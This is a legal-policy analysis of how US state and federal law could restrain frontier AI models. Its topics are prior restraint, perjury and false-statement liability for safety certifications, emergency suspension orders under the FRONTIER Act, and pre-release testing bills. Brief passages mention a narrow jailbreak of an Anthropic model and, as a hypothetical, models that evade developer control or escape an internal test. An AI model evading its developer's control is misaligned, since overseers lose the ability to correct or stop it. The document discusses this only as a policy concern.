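An order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, which is very hard to justify under the First Amendment. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". If releasing a model is speech, an attorney general would have trouble meeting that standard with a few test results.

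Developers have some precedent for calling software speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's export licences were a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. A developer could also cite a September 2026 decision about rent-setting software, described in Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). New York had barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. The judge temporarily blocked the ban because it probably restricted more protected speech than necessary, partly by failing to distinguish public from private data. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider.

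The state would argue that it wants to control what a model does, regardless of any message the developer wants to express. Model weights are billions of numbers that people run on a machine and do not read. The California Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which concerned a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated the program as speech, but held that an injunction against posting it would not be a prior restraint if the order protected trade secrets and did not depend on the program's message. The injunction failed on remand because so many people had copied the program by then that it was no longer secret.

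The state's argument is easier to make about a model that can hack computers on its own than about one that answers questions on biology. With the biology model, the danger comes from information it gives a user, which looks much more like speech. Even then, a court might allow a restraint if the stakes were high enough. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, citing the risk of nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

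No appellate court appears to have decided whether releasing a frontier model is protected speech. An attorney general would therefore be wise to request a narrow order, such as a temporary ban on publishing weights or on offering the model without a particular safeguard. A judge who considered the model partly speech could still uphold such an order if it served an important public interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

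Compliance injunctions avoid most of this objection but raise another, because they make a company publish something. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court considered these reports opinion on controversial subjects. A transparency report on a frontier model contains more plain fact, including the model's release date and test results. The summary of catastrophic risks is more open to this objection, since a developer may sincerely believe that its model poses none and object to the state making it discuss them.

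## Perjury and other criminal exposure for false safety statements

The first version of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify some of their safety claims under penalty of perjury, which makes a deliberate lie a crime. An officer who knowingly signed a false safety statement would have risked prison, which, unlike a fine, a company cannot cover from its revenue.

### What developers would have certified

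The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer that made the determination had to explain its basis in a certification, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology.

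The certification gave the developer an exemption. A developer that could not certify could still train the model, but it first had to secure the weights, build a shutdown capability and write a safety protocol, and it could not proceed if an unreasonable risk remained. An officer's refusal to sign would therefore have required the company to take more precautions, but would not necessarily have stopped the project.

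A developer that had started training without a positive safety determination had to test the finished model and then make one of two further certifications. If the results supported a positive determination, it had to certify this within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release. If they did not, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual certification describing the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that the safety protocol would prove inadequate. The words "under penalty of perjury" appeared only in the clause on the certification before training, although the bill's official summary linked perjury to the annual one.

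The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes a March amendment that protected good-faith errors. A developer that made such an error in its determination would count as complying with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The protection did not cover an unreasonable determination, such as one that ignored a danger another developer had already found in a similar model.

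In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and kept the annual certification. By August, the perjury clause applied to that certification, so an officer would have had to swear to an assessment of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them.

### What a perjury case requires

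To convict someone of perjury over a written statement in California, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- the person signed under penalty of perjury and knew it
- they willfully stated that something was true although they knew it was false
- the false information was material, meaning that it would probably influence the decision at issue
- they delivered the document intending others to treat it as true

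The maximum sentence is four years. The prosecutor cannot prove that the statement was false solely through one witness who contradicts it. If an employee testified that the company had skipped its biology tests, the state would need other evidence, such as the test logs.

An honest mistake is not perjury because the person did not know the statement was false. Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that a model failed every test of its ability to help with a virus, and later learns that an engineer mislabelled the results. The officer did not commit perjury, having believed the certification was true. A forecast is even harder to prosecute, because an officer who writes that the company expects its safeguards to hold has lied only if the company expected them to fail.

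California's perjury law can apply to people who sign without checking. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as a statement they know to be false. An officer who had seen no results and did not know whether anyone had run the tests could therefore commit perjury by swearing that the model had passed them. Adding "according to the testing team" could avoid this problem and keep the statement accurate, but it gives the state less information.

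### The dispute over jail

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter against SB 1047 in June 2024. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Others claimed that the Frontier Model Division could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research, as quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*.

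Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He pointed out that people already sign driver's licence applications and tax returns under penalty of perjury, and that neither a good-faith mistake nor a wrong prediction about a model is perjury. Brookings agreed that courts would probably not apply the perjury provision as Y Combinator had described it.

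*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the trade group Chamber of Progress, gives the example of a criminal who writes his own malicious code but uses an AI model to write the email that delivers it. The group suggested that the state might then investigate the developer for perjury, which it compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But the comparison would fit only if Ford had sworn to something about the Mustang that it knew was untrue.

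Wiener was right about what the crime covers, but critics had a better argument about the certification before training. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that nobody could account for a model's hazardous capabilities before training it. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The bill required less, since developers only had to "reasonably exclude" the danger. Still, an officer who promised without qualification that an untrained model would be harmless would have claimed to know something nobody could know, which section 125 punishes.

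In an August 2 letter, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it argued that the certification required imprecise judgments about the size and likelihood of harms, so an officer who left out a severe but unlikely outcome might fear prosecution. The firm predicted that this fear would discourage AI development in California. It also expected lawyers to tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the filings less informative, and cited research finding that analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much.

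Even an honest officer could reasonably have had this fear. Suppose an engineer emails the chief technology officer to say that the virology results look worrying. The officer reads the email, disagrees for good reasons and signs the certification. If someone later uses the model in an attack, a prosecutor could present the email as proof that the officer knew the certification was false. A jury might well acquit, but only after years of investigation. But an officer worried about such an email might also ask for another week of virology tests before signing, which is what supporters of the clause would have wanted.

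### The August change and what remained

The August 15 amendments removed the perjury clause. Calvin explained that they changed "certifications" of compliance to "statements" of compliance, which developers would send to the attorney general because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. He wrote that the bill now imposed no new criminal liability and that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply to the statements.

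A senior officer still had to sign the statement, and the enrolled bill also required it to describe how that officer had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed. This would have made it harder for an officer to sign without reading anything and then claim ignorance.

Knowingly lying in a safety statement could probably still have led to prison. Section 115 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, with a sentence of up to three years. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeals court applied the law to false fishing records filed with the state's wildlife agency, and a safety statement required by statute seems at least as formal. Defence lawyers would have argued that a safety statement is not an instrument, a word traditionally associated with deeds and similar legal papers.

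The amendment therefore changed less than either side suggested. An honest mistake was not a crime under either version, and an officer who lied risked prosecution under both. But the word "perjury" would no longer have appeared above the officer's signature, and a prosecutor would first have had to win an argument about the meaning of "instrument".

### Civil rules against false statements

The laws that followed rely on fines. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its safety framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same rule, and Illinois's SB 315, which broadly follows these two laws, probably does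 too.

The exemption applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Suppose a chief executive says in an interview that a new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. She believes this because she read a one-page summary of the test report, but the full report records two tests in which the model gave useful help. She has not committed perjury, since she was not under oath and did not know the statement was false. The company may still owe a fine, because a court could decide that a reasonable executive would have read the full report before making the claim.

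New York's original RAISE Act prohibited "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to National Law Review. An attorney general would therefore have had to prove what the company knew. The amended Act drops that requirement and also covers statements outside those documents, such as those made in an interview. The amendment made the law stricter on this point, even though it cut the fines. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* notes that the original bill also avoided criminal liability.

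The New York ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but they would owe no fine under the Act for breaking it.

General criminal law also covers some of the documents these statutes require. In New York, knowingly offering a false document for filing with a public office is a misdemeanour, or a felony with up to four years in prison if the person intended to defraud the state. This could apply to the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to DIGIT. It probably would not apply to a transparency report, because the developer posts it on its own website instead of filing it.

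The FRONTIER Act would close much of that gap at the federal level by requiring developers to send documents to the Commerce Department. Under a general federal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a material false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was not made under oath. The same law would cover material that developers gave to the Department of Energy under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

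| Text | Who answers for a false statement | Required state of mind | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as introduced | The person who signs | Knew it was false | 4 years in prison |
| SB 1047, enrolled | The person who files it, if section 115 applies | Knew it was false | 3 years in prison |
| RAISE Act as passed | The company | Knew it was false | $10 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | The company | None, but a reasonable good-faith statement is exempt | $1 million |
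| FRONTIER Act filings, under general federal law | The person or company responsible | Knowing and willful | 5 years in prison |

### Officer certification in New York

RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back the requirement that an officer sign a company's filings, PYMNTS reports. Those filings would include risk assessments every 90 days and quarterly reports on automated research, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. Press accounts, such as StateScoop's, mention no criminal penalty for a false certification. An officer who lied could still be charged under New York's law on false filings. Perjury would apply only if the officer had to swear to the certification or affirm it under penalty of perjury.

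DIGIT, which would enforce much of this system, belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which has experience with such certifications. Since 2018, the department has required banks and insurers to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In 2022, the cruise company Carnival, which held a state licence to sell insurance, paid the department $5 million over violations that included improper certifications, and no officer went to jail. The department now requires the chief executive and the head of information security to sign, and lets a company that has not complied file an acknowledgment of where it fell short.

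The same department had a dispute much like California's after it proposed in 2015 that a senior bank officer certify the bank's systems for detecting money laundering. The proposal warned that an officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certification might face criminal penalties, and banks objected that "incorrect" could include an honest error. The 2016 final rule kept the annual filing but dropped the warning.

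Certification also works better if someone else checks the facts. Another New York bill, Senate Bill S10373, would have an outside verifier report whether a large developer's statements about risk conflict with the verifier's own findings. A prosecutor would then learn of any conflict, but would still have to show that the officer knew about it.

### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest working model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them. Section 906 requires another certification and makes false ones a crime. An officer who certifies a report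 knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the certification is willful.

The first major test was HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, testified that he at first refused to sign the report due in August 2002, when the new law had just taken effect. He then gave in and signed. Smith soon left the finance job, and his successor signed the next quarterly report. In March 2003, Smith went to federal investigators, and the fraud became public.

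Both men pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, as did the company's three previous finance chiefs. Prosecutors also charged the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with false certification and other crimes. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and when they have, they have usually also brought fraud charges that already carry long sentences. No chief executive of a major Wall Street bank went to prison for a false certification after the 2008 financial crisis. As in a perjury case, the difficulty is proving what a senior person knew about work that others did.

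Civil enforcement has been easier. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, can sue officers who certify false reports. Another section can require an officer to repay bonuses and stock profits if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if someone else committed the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the commission never accused him of taking part in the fraud. The California and New York AI laws have no equivalent repayment rule, though such a rule would take money from an executive personally without requiring proof of a lie.

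The certifications may have worked despite the low number of prosecutions, since an officer who refuses to sign a false report, or corrects it first, has committed no crime to prosecute. Many chief executives also protect themselves by having the managers below them sign for the parts of the accounts they handle. If an AI developer did the same, the head of biology testing would have to sign before the chief technology officer did. A warning that might otherwise stay in an email would then reach someone who could delay the launch.

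### When nobody will sign

A required signature can delay a release even though the state punishes perjury only afterward. If release is illegal without the signature and every eligible officer refuses to lie, the company has to wait until the statement is true. An insurer or employer may cover an officer's legal fees but cannot serve the officer's prison sentence, so a small chance of conviction may matter more to the officer than a $1 million fine matters to the company.

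Both the introduced and enrolled versions of SB 1047 let a developer release a trained model and file the compliance document up to 30 days later. A cautious officer, expecting to sign, would have checked the facts before launch, but one who found a problem afterward could only have refused to sign once customers already had the model. The certifications in RAISE Act 2.0 also appear to be due on a set schedule, so an officer might not sign anything about a new model until weeks after its launch.

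The wording of a safety statement matters as much as its timing. Suppose the law barred release until the chief technology officer signed this sentence: "We ran all 200 tests listed in our safety framework, and the complete results are attached." If the company had run only 140, the officer would have to lie or wait for the other 60. But an officer who could choose the words might write "We completed the testing we considered appropriate" and sign it truthfully without waiting. For this reason, the Securities and Exchange Commission prescribes the exact text of the section 302 certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, although that text includes the phrase "based on my knowledge", which limits the certification to what the officer knows.

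Fixed wording works less well for statements about danger. Nobody could honestly swear that a powerful model will never help cause a catastrophe. If the law required officers to swear this, honest ones would refuse for safe and dangerous models alike, and the company might look for someone less scrupulous. Most officers would sign if the law instead let them say they believed the risk was acceptable, because most do believe it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could have had an officer sign a statement that the company believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, then released the model the same day.

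A company can also replace an officer who refuses to sign, as HealthSouth's change of finance chief suggests. SB 1047 would have accepted the signature of anyone more senior than the chief technology officer, so the chief executive could have signed instead. This would have been risky if the officer had explained the refusal in writing, because the written explanation would help prove what the chief executive knew. A law could increase that risk by requiring the company to send any refusal to the attorney general before release.

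If a statute required a signed statement of fact before release, the attorney general could enforce that requirement without waiting for a perjury case. A missing signature is easy to prove, and a judge could order the company not to release the model until an officer signed.

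## Government orders and approvals that hold a model back

A judge can stop a launch only after someone sues, and the government may need days to assemble the evidence. Several bills in Congress would let a federal official halt a model by order. Others would keep new models off the market until a federal agency has had a chance to examine them. No US law in force specifically gives officials such power over AI models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company cut off all users of both models for 19 days.

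### What the Secretary of Commerce would have to find

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the introduced text listed by LegiScan, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore stop a training run, or stop a company from using a model for its own research, before any release.

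The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk are the same as in the state laws, and the risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk even if the disaster itself is not imminent. For example, a model that could help a group build a biological weapon over the next two years poses a material risk today. A developer would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, because nearly every catastrophic risk is present or impending. The literal reading would give the Secretary much wider power than the developer's reading.

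The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them to the model in a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the rest of the system, but does not need that official's agreement.

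The Secretary could order restrictions on particular users, uses or means of access, or allow the activity only with specified safeguards, instead of banning the model outright. For a model that is good at virology, an order might forbid publishing the weights but let the developer keep selling access through a filtered service.

For the largest developers, the warning might come from the independent verification organization that the bill requires them to hire. If the organization determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an order but does not have to issue one. No such organization would assess smaller developers, so for them the department would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and its own testing.

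### Which companies and models an order covers

An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and helps with the activity it forbids. A cloud company that kept hosting a suspended model for customers would probably violate the order.

Unless it says otherwise, an order covers any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. The order also covers any model that someone later trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This would stop a developer from copying most of the suspended model's abilities into a new one. The training rule does not automatically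 cover a model trained this way before the order, though the Secretary could name that model too.

These rules determine which models an order covers. But like an injunction, the order binds only the developer and people connected with it, so anyone else who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### Forty-five days, then ninety

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk but no technical assessment. The developer must first get notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. In that case, the chance to fix the problem must come promptly after the order.

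| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

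A developer can shorten this schedule by requesting a hearing early. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that comes before day 45. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 31, the order lapses on day 38.

At the hearing, the developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary also makes the decision, or picks the hearing officer.

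To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full written finding while the provisional order is still in effect. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary must also have decided the case by then. If the Secretary has not reached a decision by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the department cannot issue another against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the developer never requests a hearing, the final order can come as soon as the ten days have passed.

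A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. A suspension could last for years if the department kept finding the danger unchanged.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those criteria or the imminent risk has passed. A developer that thinks it has done enough can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary can reject a second application without much consideration if it contains nothing new.

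The department would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Customers would notice that a service had stopped, but for up to 45 days only the company, the department and a few congressional committees might know the official reason.

### When a court could step in

Under the bill, no court could lift a provisional order before a final order replaces it, except on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that thought the Secretary had misread a test result would have to wait for the final order. If the provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, no judge would decide whether the Secretary had been right.

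A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges usually ask whether the official considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, and they tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions.

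Section 8 would let the government stop a model much more easily than an injunction does. To get an injunction, the government must first convince a judge that irreparable harm is likely. Under Section 8, the Secretary would make the prediction, and a judge would later check that it was reasonable. A Secretary could plausibly call even a 2 percent chance of thousands of deaths a material risk.

### The price of disobeying

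Anyone bound by an order who violates it could owe up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. That is ten times the daily maximum for the bill's ordinary duties. In the earlier example of a new model that brought in an extra $1.3 million a day, the company would expect to lose money by defying the order if it saw more than a 13 percent chance of paying the maximum. The real chance would be much higher, because the department would be watching a model it had just suspended.

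The US attorney general could also ask the Washington court to enforce the order. If the government shows that someone has violated it or "is about to" do so, the judge must issue an injunction, even without proof of irreparable harm. A leaked email announcing a launch for the next morning might be enough evidence of an upcoming violation. The developer could not use that case to argue that a final order was invalid.

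A person who willfully violates an order, or who directs or induces someone else to do so, could go to prison for up to 10 years and be fined up to $1 million per violation. A chief executive who told engineers to launch a suspended model would be easier to convict than one who signed a doubtful safety statement, because the prosecutor would only have to prove that the executive knew about the order and deliberately broke it, not what the executive believed about the model's dangers.

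### The June 2026 export-control halt

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that export restrictions now applied to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected partners because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The company had released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to provide information about security flaws in websites. The jailbreak was narrow, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

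The letter barred Anthropic from making the models available to foreign nationals, in theory including its own employees. Anthropic blocked everyone's access to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and the company restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

The legal basis was export-control law, though the News Wire account does not name a specific regulation. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology, and its rules treat sharing that technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Commerce can sometimes impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Whether these rules apply to an online model is debatable, because its users receive answers but not the weights.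 But the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of court review, so Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the letter quickly.

Critics complained that a few officials had acted in secret, based on reports the public could not see. Under section 8, Lutnick could have imposed the same restriction, since an order can apply to specific categories of users. He would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, at least provisionally, state what would end the restriction, and send Congress a copy within three days. But a 19-day halt would have ended within the 45 days of a provisional order, so a judge might not have reviewed it.

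The FRONTIER Act is also meant to stop officials from using other laws to get around section 8. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the section as the only way any federal actor, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once to block it.

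The clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the government's reason for acting, so it might not prevent a repeat of June. A narrow jailbreak that reveals flaws in websites is far less serious than 50 deaths. Commerce could say it wanted to keep a useful hacking tool away from foreign governments, an ordinary purpose of export controls, and the clause would probably not apply. The government would then face strict procedures when it feared a catastrophe but could still use the looser export rules when it feared something smaller. A developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but would need internal government documents to prove it.

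### Asking a judge first

Four months after the halt, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would prevent Commerce from shutting down a model on its own, even if it found an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports, from a copy obtained by Politico, that Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to order the suspension. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

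Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act lists more sources of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

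Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. The framework's rules would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in whom a delay harms. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops at once, and the developer may wait 40 days for a hearing decision and longer for a judge's ruling. Under Anthropic's draft, the model keeps running until Commerce persuades the court. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so when the evidence is ready, which would often be soon enough for a model on the developer's own servers. A day could be too long if the developer was about to publish the weights, or if the model was already acting outside the developer's control.

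Senate negotiators have considered a mixture of the two. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat involved. They discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products. They also debated a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. By September 29, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The three senators are not known to have introduced a bill. In November, Cruz was hoping for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

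The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, is also still an outline. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Waiting for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would also require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or stop their systems, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency section assumes they have.

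According to Broadband Breakfast, companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would generally reach $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

This procedure starts only after an incident, so it is poorly suited to stopping a first release. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would therefore not cover a model that escaped from an internal test before release.

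The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. Without such a reference in the Kill Switch Act, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable in the emergencies Lieu designed such orders for.

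### Testing before release

Under all the proposals above, a developer may release its model unless someone intervenes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead require a developer to join a Department of Energy testing program before deploying a system. The developer would have to hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the daily fines in the other bills are maximums that a court can reduce.

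The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no score that a system must reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming test results. The department's main leverage would be its requests. A developer that had not yet supplied the requested training data would be out of compliance and unable to deploy, so a long list of requests could delay a launch for weeks. The bill sets no deadline after which the developer could deploy anyway.

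A newer House bill does include a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

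In the example of a model worth an extra $1.3 million a day, a 30-day wait would cost $39 million in revenue and a 60-day wait $78 million. Every covered developer would lose some revenue this way, even if its model is safe, though it could reduce the loss by submitting the model while it finishes its own tests. An emergency order delays only the models that officials consider dangerous, but it works only if officials notice the danger in time.

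President Trump's executive order of June 2 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rejects mandatory licensing. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. The House version sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual level, and reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years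 in prison. Delays in setting up the department would prolong the pause, whereas a slow review under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill lets the release go ahead.

New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would add a power to limit how much computing a developer uses. A limit on training could take effect before a dangerous model exists, and a limit on running a finished model could slow the automated research a company does with it. Inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. But developers train most of their models outside New York, and a company would argue that the state cannot limit computing at a data centre in Texas.

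| Proposal | Who can hold a model back | Ground | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger | Contempt of court, as with other injunctions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Up to $20 million a day |
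| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The statute itself | Not taking part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Sanders–Casar bills | The statute itself | Safety rules not yet in place | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations |

### Is the threshold too high?

Fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage is a high threshold, as press reports on Anthropic's draft noted. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by leading AI companies has come close to it. But the figures describe harm that might happen, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster of that size. An official could meet the threshold with good evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a virus.

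The FRONTIER Act has a more serious gap between unacceptable and imminent danger. The bill calls safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an independent verification organization concluded that a model failed this test but that the risk was not yet imminent, the developer could still release it, and section 8 would give the Secretary no power to object. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credits the bill with a way to halt deployment but criticises it for leaving the first decision to companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards. A release ban tied to such standards would close much of the gap if the government could write ones that distinguish dangerous models from merely powerful ones.

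### Misuse, and failure to use it

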